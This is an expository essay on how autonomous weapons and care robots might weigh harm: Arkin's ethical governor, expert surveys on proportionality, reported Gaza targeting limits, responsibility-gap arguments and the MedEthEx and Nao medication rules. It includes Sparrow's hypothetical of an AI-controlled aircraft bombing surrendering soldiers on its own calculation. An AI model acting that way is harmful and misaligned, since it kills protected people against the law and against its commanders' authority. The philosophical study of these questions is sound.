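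For step 5, Arkin's team used a table that matched each target's score to the level of civilian harm it justified. A score of 1 justified no harm, 2 justified "low" harm, 3 and 4 justified "medium" harm, and 5 justified "high" harm. The team described these values as purely hypothetical. But as written, the table sets no upper limit on civilian harm for a top-priority target, even though proportionality applies to such targets too.

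The prototype flew simulated missions. In one demonstration, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the permitted zone and proposed to attack. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and vetoed the attack. In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected positions where the blast would reach the hospital or the flats, found one that spared both, and permitted an attack that might kill the people in the taxi.

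The program reached that result by trying weapons from most to least effective and stopping once the harm was low enough. It therefore never checked whether a smaller weapon could have stopped the convoy and spared the taxi. In the team's invented figures, the smaller missile had only a 20% chance of stopping a convoy, against 90% for the bomb, so the bomb may have been the right choice. But the duty to take precautions requires comparing the two weapons, which the program did not do.

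People had supplied nearly all the difficult inputs. They wrote the rules, drew the permitted zones, scored the target, filled in the table of acceptable harm and invented the weapons data. The simulator also supplied a reliable label for each object, such as "soldier" or "taxi". Arkin's team called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research. The demonstrations show that a program can apply a given set of rules consistently and veto an attack for a reason that a person can read. They are not evidence that it would recognise a funeral from the air, or that the rules were right.

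There is little public evidence that any real weapon uses the veto. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design, and that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project. The estimation step has gone further towards practical use. Defense Daily describes a US tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, that automates much of the work of estimating collateral damage, but its estimates inform a human planner and the tool does not block a weapon.

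### Asking experts for the right number

Somebody had to decide how many deaths each level of military necessity would justify in Arkin's table. If experts broadly agreed, a programmer could copy their answers. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, tested whether experts agree. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

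Every participant read about two attacks in a war between two states, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. The descriptions said there was no less harmful way to gain the same military advantage, so that participants would judge only proportionality. Those who considered the target legitimate could then allow the attack only if it put no civilians at risk, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, give the maximum number of civilian deaths they would accept, or decline to answer.

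Academics and officers mostly gave a number, which suggests that they understood the principle. The public divided fairly evenly between the three substantive answers. But the experts' numbers varied widely. For the headquarters, the academics' median was 125 deaths, but a quarter of them answered 50 or fewer and a quarter answered 500 or more. The officers' median was 50. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* reports that even the academics' 40th and 60th percentiles differed by 100 deaths.

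The experts did better on other tests. Academics and officers usually allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the principle requires, while the public did not do so reliably. The researchers also varied irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions and the mention of an arbitrary figure of 30 deaths. They found no significant bias in the officers, but the academics were as easily swayed as the public. American academics and officers were more permissive than foreign ones and agreed less with one another. Neither an academic's discipline nor an officer's combat experience made a real difference.

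The experiment may exaggerate the disagreement. The participants read short descriptions and had to imagine how much the headquarters mattered to the war. Officers planning a real attack would have intelligence reports, legal advice and colleagues to argue with, which might bring their numbers closer together. But these would mainly help with the factual questions. They would not supply the "coefficient", Sulitzeanu-Kenan's term in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* for the number by which one would multiply military value to get a permitted number of deaths. He says the researchers had hoped experts would help them find it.

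Politics may account for some of the spread. In a separate experiment described by the Israel Democracy Institute, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged a plan for a targeted killing. Their answers changed sensibly with the importance of the goal and the harm to bystanders, but the average probability of calling a plan proportionate was 90.9% among "hawks", 78.1% among "centrists" and 52.1% among "doves". A hospital would probably face complaints if it trained software on one political group's judgements, and an army would have at least as much reason to worry.

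Averaging the answers does not solve the problem. For the headquarters, the academics' mean was 2,027 deaths, about 16 times their median, because a few people gave very large numbers. A programmer who used the mean would permit an attack that most of the academics would forbid, while the median would still be too high for about half of them and too low for the rest. Training a model on thousands of expert judgements would hide this choice inside the model without removing it. The model might give the same answer every time, which is an improvement on a group of people who disagree, but that answer could still be wrong.

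*In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article on the study, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer commenting on the findings, would shift attention to the process before an attack and the investigation after it. Software is better suited to this than to weighing deaths against military gain, because a program can block a weapon's release until somebody has checked the no-strike list, estimated the number of people nearby and recorded the reasons for attacking. The data could also support a crude safeguard, such as sending any strike with more than 50 expected civilian deaths to a senior panel, because a quarter of the academics would not accept more than that even for the enemy's main headquarters. Falling below that threshold would not show that a strike was acceptable.

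### Software and permitted deaths in Gaza

A *New York Times* investigation of Israeli bombing in Gaza, published in December 2024, is the most detailed public account of such limits in a recent war. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to a Reuters summary in GDN Online. The reporters wrote that after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. They could target ordinary fighters at home with their families, whereas earlier rules had allowed attacks on these fighters only when they were alone outside.

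Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) gives the previous limit as zero to five civilians, and adds that senior commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100. The military reportedly ran out of targets vetted before the war and used a new artificial intelligence system to find more. It also replaced some detailed surveillance with estimates of civilian presence based on mobile phone use, a method the Reuters report in Nukta calls a "crude statistical model".

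In a 700-word reply, the Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but maintained that it had consistently used lawful means and methods, The Jerusalem Post reports. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* describes the reply as a denial of the allegations. The Jerusalem Post also points out that international law does not require "roof knocks", the warning strikes that the military reportedly used less often after October 2023.

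A limit of 20 does not by itself prove that any strike was unlawful, because proportionality depends on the target. Israeli officials quoted anonymously by Just Security, an American law and policy journal, said they were hitting targets they would not have considered worth the risk to civilians in a smaller conflict. They could argue that the same target had become more valuable in a larger war. But the treaty requires the harm to be weighed against the "concrete and direct" advantage from the attack, and an allowance for a whole category of low-ranking fighters makes it easy to skip that comparison. If a fighter regularly walked to work alone, attacking him at home would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions.

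Relying on phone data could make such a limit much less protective than it looks. Suppose a building housed 40 people before the war, and phone activity in the district has since fallen by three-quarters. A simple model would estimate that ten people remain, so a strike would pass a limit of 20. But if the remaining families had gathered in that building, or could not charge their phones, 40 people might be inside. Such an error is likely to affect many buildings at once, because the model applies the same assumption everywhere.

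Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes the monitoring group's data, which include 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The data show the scale of the bombing, but not whether a given death resulted from the higher limit, a bad estimate or software that picked the wrong person.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* had published a more specific allegation about a system called Lavender. Six intelligence officers told the magazine that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The military denied using artificial intelligence to identify people as terrorists and described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence.

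### Recommending a target and attacking one

The software in these accounts reportedly suggested targets or estimated how many civilians were nearby, and people approved the strikes. None of the accounts describes an autonomous weapon, which would have attacked without that approval.

Where to put a safeguard depends on whether the system recommends targets or attacks them autonomously. An officer using a recommendation system can ask for more surveillance, reject a name or wait until the person is away from home. This protects civilians only if the officer has enough time and information to disagree with the software. If the officer spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is a man, the approval adds little to the machine's judgement about whether he is a fighter. With an autonomous weapon, the officer has to exercise judgement before launch, by limiting where and when it can attack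 and what kinds of target. Whether it is morally permissible to leave the later decision to the weapon is a separate question.

Drones in Ukraine fall between these two kinds of system. By 2025, manufacturers there were supplying guidance software that takes over in the last part of a flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows it and strikes without further instructions. Because the pilot chooses the target, the drone is closer to a guided missile than to a weapon that selects its own targets. But if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle after the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. Software that only follows the vehicle will not call it off either, because it does not estimate harm to people nearby.

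A drone that searched an area for any vehicle of a certain type would go further and select the target itself. For use on an empty stretch of front line, its designers might reasonably set the limit on civilian deaths to zero and make the drone abandon an attack whenever it detected anyone who might be a civilian. This would avoid weighing civilian lives against military gain, provided that the drone could detect the civilians. In a city, the same drone could seldom attack, so its owners would have a strong incentive to raise the limit.

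### A soldier's life and a foreign civilian's

Many precautions protect civilians by putting soldiers at greater risk. In NATO's air campaign against Serbia in 1999, pilots flew high to stay safe, which increased the danger to people on the ground, according to the Jerusalem research institute JCFA. A program that chooses between such tactics needs a weight for a soldier's life relative to a foreign civilian's, even if nobody has discussed what that weight should be.

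Suppose a gunman is firing from a house. An air strike would kill him and an expected six civilians, without endangering the attacker's soldiers. Sending soldiers into the house would kill an expected one soldier and one civilian. If one soldier's life counts as much as *w* civilian lives, the air strike is equivalent to 6 civilian deaths and the assault to *w* + 1. The program will send the soldiers if *w* is less than 5 and bomb the house if *w* is more than 5.

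Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, set out three positions in the debate. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, put the safety of a state's own soldiers ahead of foreign civilians in territory the state does not control. They see a soldier as a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, whose state needs a very good reason to endanger him. They also hold that militants who fight from among civilians are responsible for endangering them. A programmer who treated this priority as absolute would set *w* to infinity, and the program would bomb the house whether six civilians were inside or sixty. Kasher and Yadlin still accept proportionality, so a program faithful to their view would need a separate limit on civilian deaths.

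Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer argue that soldiers should take the same care around foreign civilians as around their own, because soldiers carry the weapons and create the danger, and civilians on both sides are equally entitled to protection from it. This argument does not set a value for *w*, but an engineer could test whether a program follows it by replacing the people in the house with citizens of the attacking state and running the program again. If the program now sends in soldiers where it previously chose the bomb, it gives foreign lives a lower weight.

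The third position is David Luban's, that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal value. This sets *w* to 1, so in this example the program sends the soldiers, because two expected deaths are better than six. It is the easiest view to code. But if the assault would kill two soldiers and no civilians, and the air strike would kill one civilian, the program would choose the air strike, although many people think accepting risk to protect civilians is part of a soldier's job.

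The law does not supply a value for *w* either. The proportionality rule does not mention the attacker's own troops, and lawyers disagree about whether their safety counts as part of an attack's military advantage. Danger to soldiers can also make a precaution unfeasible. Software that included their safety in both places might count the same soldier twice, as a reason why the air strike is valuable and as a reason why the assault is unfeasible. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that a proportionality judgement should also include the psychological harm that soldiers suffer from fighting and killing.

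Sending a robot into the house would remove much of the conflict. Arkin argued that a robot does not need to defend itself and should put civilian lives above its own survival. It could wait for a clearer view of the gunman while he shot at it, which few commanders would ask of a soldier. But soldiers elsewhere may depend on the robot's support, and a force with only one robot left might drop the bomb rather than lose it. The program would then also need a weight for the robot.

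## Whether a machine should make the decision to kill

Suppose an army had settled all these weights, and its weapon could estimate civilian harm as well as a good officer. Many philosophers would still object to letting the weapon decide whom to kill, and their objection would have to rest on something other than poor estimates.

### Nobody to hold responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead. His argument runs as follows:

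1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the machine to learn from experience and cannot predict or control what it will do.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chooses its own targets, and officers do not answer for subordinates who depart from their orders.
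4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, but objects to a weapon that makes this the normal result. He adds that the life of a machine sophisticated enough to suffer punishment would probably have moral value too, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would gain little.

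Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the premise about commanders. They compare the machine with a child soldier, who also acts with some independence but cannot bear full responsibility. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, is responsible for the killings those children committed. Likewise, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes. On this view, an officer who launches a machine that is not competent to choose targets is negligent, however independently the machine acts.

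Simpson and Müller do think that robots could leave a different gap, in which nobody is to blame. A bridge must meet a standard of reliability, which they call its *tolerance level*. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that met the right standard, nobody is at fault. Similarly, a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000 may still be worth selling, and its maker may owe those patients compensation without deserving blame. By the same reasoning, a robot that attacked one civilian for every 100 fighters might be permissible, unless morality requires such weapons to make no mistakes.

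### Who carries the risk

The argument for requiring perfection is that civilians never agreed to this danger and seem to get nothing in return. Simpson and Müller test this argument by comparing policies for a population of 20 million. They take the first two policies from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
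| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Fewer people die under Policy F than under E, but F makes a million people five times less safe than if the government had done nothing, for the benefit of everyone else. Autonomous weapons look rather like F, because they protect the attacker's soldiers and expose foreign civilians to a new danger.

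Simpson and Müller reply that a war fought with robots should be compared with the war that human soldiers would otherwise fight. If a civilian's risk of unjust death is lower when the force includes robots, the weapons resemble policy G, which makes everyone safer but benefits some people more than others. Policy H would be fairer, but it is not available, because the machines remove the soldiers' risk entirely and leave civilians with some.

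Simpson and Müller conclude that an army may use autonomous weapons only if r₂ is lower than r₁ and as low as the technology allows. This rules out protecting soldiers by exposing foreign civilians to more danger, which Kasher and Yadlin might permit because they give priority to soldiers. Simpson and Müller think some weapons could meet this standard, especially underwater, in air-to-air combat and against armoured vehicles with distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

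This is a good answer to Sparrow, but r₂ is harder to calculate than it looks. A weapon that recognises rifles by their shape might make most villagers safer but endanger a farmer who carries long tools. The farmer is then like the unlucky million in policy F, even though the village's average risk has fallen. The number of attacks may also change. If robots halved civilian deaths per strike, but an army launched three times as many strikes because it no longer risked its pilots, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war, and claim only to have found two necessary conditions for using them.

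Others try to supply a responsible person. Schieman, who rejects Sparrow's conclusion, notes that people who release robots into a war obviously bear some responsibility for what the robots do. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that somebody accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. The victims' relatives would then have someone to hold responsible. But it would be unjust to imprison a general for an attack he neither ordered nor could have foreseen, even if he had accepted responsibility in advance, unless he was negligent in some other way.

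The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests holding the robot itself responsible. A useful military robot would need some way to register criticism and revise its behaviour, which the essay calls "machine guilt", and such a robot might deserve blame even if it felt no pain. If a robot had bombed a group of prisoners, this could make it less likely to do so again, but the victims' relatives would probably not regard a software update as punishment.

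### Judgement and the right reasons

In a 2015 article, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two objections to letting a machine decide to kill. In the first, they claim that a soldier needs moral judgement, such as the ability to see which facts matter morally in a new situation. They argue that nobody can reduce this ability to a list of rules and that a machine can only follow rules, so no machine can have it.

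The Gradient replies that this picture of artificial intelligence is outdated. Nobody wrote rules telling AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, which positions were strong. It learned to recognise them, and a military system might learn to recognise morally important features of a battlefield in the same way. But AlphaGo could test its judgement against the result of each game. There is no agreed measure of whether civilian deaths were excessive, and the experts whom Statman and colleagues questioned gave widely different numbers. A weapon could therefore match a good officer at estimating deaths and still have no reliable way to learn how many are too many.

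The other objection would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but who obeys every rule. Most people would be troubled by an army that knowingly sent him to fight. Purves and colleagues argue that a soldier should kill only for the right reasons and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all, so there is something wrong with sending it too.

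One objection is that the racist has bad motives and the machine has none. Purves and colleagues respond with a second example, a sociopath who feels nothing about the people he kills. But much of the unease about him probably comes from doubt that he will follow the rules, and the example is less disturbing if one assumes that he will. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard argues that both Sparrow and Purves and colleagues have an incoherent idea of the machine, because they treat it as making real decisions for which it is not responsible. If the decisions belong to the people who designed and launched it, those people can have the right reasons or the wrong ones.

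The philosopher Linda Eggert defends a version of the objection that does not depend on the racist. She thinks that people who make serious moral decisions should be able to recognise what is at stake, reason about it and care about getting it right. Nobody would knowingly appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, even one who knew the sentencing rules perfectly. She accepts that this matters much less for tasks such as sorting recycling. The objection counts against delegating decisions to kill to machines, but she does not claim that it outweighs every life a machine might save.

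### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that public morality and human dignity require people, not machines, to make decisions about life and death. The argument assumes that killing can be compatible with a person's dignity only if the killer understands what a human life is and could choose to spare it. A machine lacks this understanding, so on this view it wrongs even a soldier who is a lawful target. Sparrow makes a related point using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that hostility should be directed at a person as a person. In a later paper, *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than its critics usually admit.

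*Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (MacIntosh, 2014) gives the most direct reply. MacIntosh imagines a village about to fall to the Islamic State group, defended only by an automatic sentry gun, and thinks the villagers would be right to switch it on. A captive might also prefer a quick death from a machine to a slow beheading. In both cases the alternative is so terrible that the examples show only that people may accept an indignity to avoid it. MacIntosh thinks this is enough, since even an inherent wrong can be the lesser evil.

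He also questions whether dying at human hands is more dignified. A human killer could show mercy but chooses not to, and the victim may die knowing that the killer despises him. Being killed by a machine might be more like dying in an earthquake, where there is nobody to plead with or be despised by. This will not be true for everyone, and MacIntosh's counterexample is a dying man who would prefer a gentle death from his wife to one from a machine.

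Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument, because gunners commonly fire at people they never see. Simpson and Müller point out that hardly anyone now considers this disrespectful in itself. A defender of the argument can reply that a gunner can at least refuse to fire, although he usually knows too little about his targets to have a reason to. Simpson and Müller also expect the horror of robot killing to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. They may be right, but that would not show that the horror was mistaken. Anti-personnel mines had been familiar for decades when many states agreed to ban them in 1997.

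### Arguments for letting the machine decide

The simplest argument for letting machines make the decision to kill is that they might wrongly kill fewer people. French and Lindsay describe Arkin's view that rage and fear can overwhelm even trained soldiers and lead them to commit war crimes. A robot feels neither emotion and has no dead friends to avenge. Arkin concludes that using robots is better for civilians if they also follow the rules at least as well as soldiers do.

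The weak premise in Arkin's argument is that a robot would follow the rules. His ethical governor is not evidence for this, because it relied on a simulator to identify its targets. Removing emotion also removes pity, and a soldier's pity may be the last protection for villagers whose deaths a commander has ordered. Arkin could answer that a governor would veto an order to massacre them, but it would do so only if the commander had not rewritten the rules.

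MacIntosh (2016) goes further in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, arguing that the values behind the rule of law require us to automate as much of its administration as we can, including the law of war. The purpose of the rule of law, on this argument, is for everyone to live under the same principles, impartially applied. Human officials are biased, get tired and give in to temptation, but people could design machines without these failings.

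MacIntosh gives the example of a country that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that side would also use any weapons it received to take revenge for earlier religious fighting. The country could instead send autonomous weapons it had programmed itself, which would fight the enemy without taking revenge and might make a lasting peace more likely. One objection is that the machines would be free of religious bias only if the country that programmed them was. MacIntosh replies that programmers can work slowly, away from the pressure of battle, and have colleagues and outside groups check for bias. That is a real advantage over a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint, although an army at war may not let outsiders inspect its software.

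MacIntosh recognises that law often leaves room for argument. He suggests that a machine could pick at random among the interpretations the parties put forward, then search past cases for one it can support with an argument. Since several verdicts may be legally acceptable, he thinks this would be good enough. But two families living beside identical targets could then be treated differently for no reason, which conflicts with an argument from impartiality. He also admits that anyone who understands law knows that breaking it is sometimes right, and that a machine that always obeyed would not fully understand law.

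MacIntosh's earlier paper also challenges the assumption that a person should always get a last chance to reconsider. A commander may have judged the situation more clearly before the fighting started, and the enemy could hack a radio link meant for recalling a weapon. He accepts that new facts, such as many more civilians than expected, are a reason to call off an attack. This concession covers the cases that matter most to the people on the ground, so his argument works best for targets unlikely to have civilians nearby.

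### Fewer deaths or redress for the victims

Eggert uses the term *autonomised harming* for cases in which an algorithm decides whether to harm and whom. A soldier who shoots a civilian without justification breaches a duty to her and so violates her right. But a machine has no duties in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear how it could violate anyone's right. Eggert rejects the conclusion that the civilian has merely been unlucky, like someone struck by lightning, because she would then lose her claim to redress.

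Eggert thinks that a machine programmed to behave as though it had duties would still not have them, because a moral agent has to understand why a rule matters. She also argues that a weapon's rules should be stricter than a soldier's. Fear or duress may partly excuse a soldier who kills a civilian, but a robot feels no fear. Arkin counts this calm as an advantage, but on Eggert's argument it also raises the standard that the machine has to meet.

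Eggert's most difficult problem is that reducing harm may conflict with making up for it. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and investigators could identify a guilty person in 60 of those cases. Autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 40, but no one would be guilty of any of those killings. Someone who cares most about redress might prefer the soldiers. Eggert finds this preference hard to defend, since redress matters because people have rights, and respecting those rights means first of all not killing them. If both forces would wrongly kill 40 civilians, however, the possibility of redress would be a good reason to choose the soldiers. She leaves open how much weight redress should have in cases between these two.

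Separating compensation from punishment makes the conflict less severe. Compensation, unlike punishment, does not require a guilty person, and a government can owe it because it caused the harm or benefited from the weapon. A state that deployed autonomous weapons could pay every bereaved family without waiting for a trial. In the example, all 40 families might then get money and an official explanation, which is more than many of the 100 would get from an army that seldom investigates its own soldiers. The 40 families would still have nobody to blame, and Eggert thinks a world in which wrongdoers make amends is morally better than one in which somebody else pays.

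### Whether the ban on doing harm applies to a machine

Many moral rules treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, and it is not obvious that a machine "does" anything in the relevant sense. Woollard examines this with two cases in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* In the first, a trolley driver taking an injured passenger to hospital sees somebody trapped on the track. If the driver stops, the passenger will die of the injuries, and if the driver carries on, the trolley will kill the person on the track. One person dies either way, so a rule that only minimised deaths would permit either choice. Woollard thinks the driver clearly has to stop, because carrying on would be doing harm and stopping would only allow it.

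The second case replaces the trolley with a self-driving car on a narrow road and the trapped person with a pedestrian. It seems just as clear that the car should stop. But the usual ban on doing harm protects people from other agents, so lightning doesn't violate it by killing someone. When an ordinary car runs someone over, we treat the car as an extension of the driver, but a self-driving car has no driver. Woollard concludes that some constraint must apply to the car's behaviour, though its exact form is still unsettled. This seems right, since the pedestrian has done nothing to lose the protection she would have if the car had a driver.

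Eggert warns that if the constraint depended entirely on the agent, an army might escape it by using a machine. Suppose it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley partly because the act shows a fault in the person who pushes him. A robot would lack that fault, so automating the act might seem to make it permissible. She suggests basing the machine's rules on the rights of potential victims, for example by forbidding it ever to kill civilians. That rule is stricter than proportionality, which allows some civilian deaths as a side effect.

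A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people nearby will die as a side effect, differs morally from one who bombs those people to spread terror. If an autonomous weapon destroys the factory and kills the neighbours, investigators may also need to know which result it was pursuing, but with some learning systems they might not be able to find out.

### How people judge the same strike

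In *AI in the Sky* (2019), the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues describe three surveys of how the public judges people and machines in the same situation. Participants judged a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence agent that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching it would risk a child's life, but cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack.

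More than 80% said that the missile should be launched, whether the pilot or a machine was deciding. Their judgements of blame differed more between the pilot and the machines, because they explained and justified the decisions differently. They more readily saw the pilot as part of a military hierarchy, which could justify the pilot's decision but not, in their view, a machine's. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports the same broad pattern across its authors' research, that people apply the same norms to humans and machines but judge their actual decisions differently.

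Only 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the artificial intelligence agent, and only 51% about the autonomous drone. The researchers compared norms and blame only among these participants, so the results leave out the people most likely to think that a machine cannot make moral decisions.

Malle's group later tested such findings in 13 studies with 7,670 participants, using versions of the trolley problem instead of the missile strike. Participants again held humans and robots to broadly similar norms. The consistent difference was that they blamed a human less than a robot for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. They may have sympathised with a human facing an impossible choice, but the evidence for that explanation was mixed.

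*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The researchers note that the statements are poorly suited to detecting opposition that depends on results. Someone might agree with all three but change their mind after learning that a weapon would halve civilian deaths.

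None of this settles whether using the weapons is permissible. A majority can be wrong about a moral question, and blaming an agent for a particular decision is different from judging whether an army should have let it make that decision. The strike dilemma also tells participants what is at stake, so their answers cannot show how often a real weapon would mistake a family home for a terrorist compound. Public opinion matters to a government that needs support for its policy, and MacIntosh accepts that an army hoping for a lasting peace may have to respect the enemy's ideas about dignity. But Simpson and Müller's test is whether the people at risk could reasonably accept the weapon, and a survey of people the strike would never endanger is poor evidence about that.

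## How care robots weigh harm against a patient's choice

Unlike civilians near the target of an air strike, patients can refuse what is done to them, so a care robot may have to let someone come to harm because that person has chosen to take the risk. Suppose a robot brings Walter, a nursing home resident with a dangerous infection, an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, and he refuses to take it. The robot can accept his answer, remind him later or call a nurse.

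In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe training the adviser program MedEthEx on refusals like Walter's. In each case, a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind, and forcing the treatment is never an option.

Users of Jeremy, an earlier program by the same group, estimated how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person, on a scale from −2 to +2. The program multiplied each estimate by its likelihood and recommended the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues gave up on this approach because it could justify killing one person if others benefited enough. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, each of which is binding unless a stronger one overrides it. When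 duties conflict, Ross's only advice was to use intuition. MedEthEx was an attempt to learn from examples a rule for deciding which duty should prevail.

### Scores, cases and a learned rule

MedEthEx gives each action a whole-number score on each of three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. On harm, an action scores +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm to the patient, and −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. The scores for benefit work the same way, but measure improvements in the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not.

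A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure, including lack of money. The patient must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication and irrational fears.

The group then collected cases on which ethicists agree. Four of these cases were enough to train the program. The scores in the table are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

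| Case | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. A patient believes a false rumour and refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
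| 4. A patient refuses safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

Adding up the scores does not reproduce these answers. In case 1, trying again totals 3 and accepting totals −2, but the ethicists would accept. Giving the duties different weights does not help either. If the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy are *h*, *b* and *a*, accepting scores higher in case 1 only if 3*a* is greater than 4(*h* + *b*), and trying again scores higher in case 3 only if *a* is less than *h* + *b*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. The ethicists accept a fully autonomous refusal however bad the result, but fairly small harms can outweigh a refusal that is less than fully autonomous.

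Anderson and colleagues therefore used *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program starts with a rule that every action is better than every other. It receives each case twice, once with the right action first and once with the order reversed. It then adds and tightens conditions until the rule fits all the correct orderings and none of the reversed ones.

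To state the result, let H, B and A be the first action's scores for harm, benefit and autonomy minus the second action's. The first action is better if at least one of these lines is true:

- A ≥ 3
- H ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit.

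Under the rule, if Walter refuses his antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, the worker should accept his decision, although Walter will probably die. If he refuses because of a false rumour, the worker should try again, because that option has H = 4, B = 4 and A = −2, which satisfies the rule's third line.

This kind of dilemma has only 18 possible combinations, because harm and benefit each have three levels and autonomy has two. The rule accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals and challenges seven of the other nine. The Andersons report that the rule gave the right answer for the 14 combinations not in the training set.

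### From adviser to robot

*Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010) describes how the Andersons next put the rule into Nao, a humanoid robot that can walk to a patient, hand over a medicine, hold a simple conversation and send e-mails. A doctor or other overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, and the greatest benefit of the dose and how long it would take to lose that benefit. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each option satisfies or violates the three duties. It reminds the patient when a reminder becomes preferable to silence, and e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

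Suppose Walter's antibiotic is due at noon and missing it could cause severe harm (level 2) by 8 p.m. If the robot treated the harm as rising evenly, the level would reach 1 at 4 p.m., and the robot would e-mail the overseer then. It would never e-mail anyone about a vitamin tablet that Walter could skip without harm and with little loss of benefit.

The robot's version of the rule, as Scientific American gives it, drops the original's condition that the refusal must be less than fully autonomous. The robot must challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely reduce the patient's welfare, and none of the overseer's entries concerns the patient's reasons. It would therefore e-mail the overseer about Walter's religious refusal just as it would about a refusal based on a false rumour. That may be acceptable, since the overseer can then ask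 him why he refused, but the rule no longer protects the patient whose choice MedEthEx protected most firmly.

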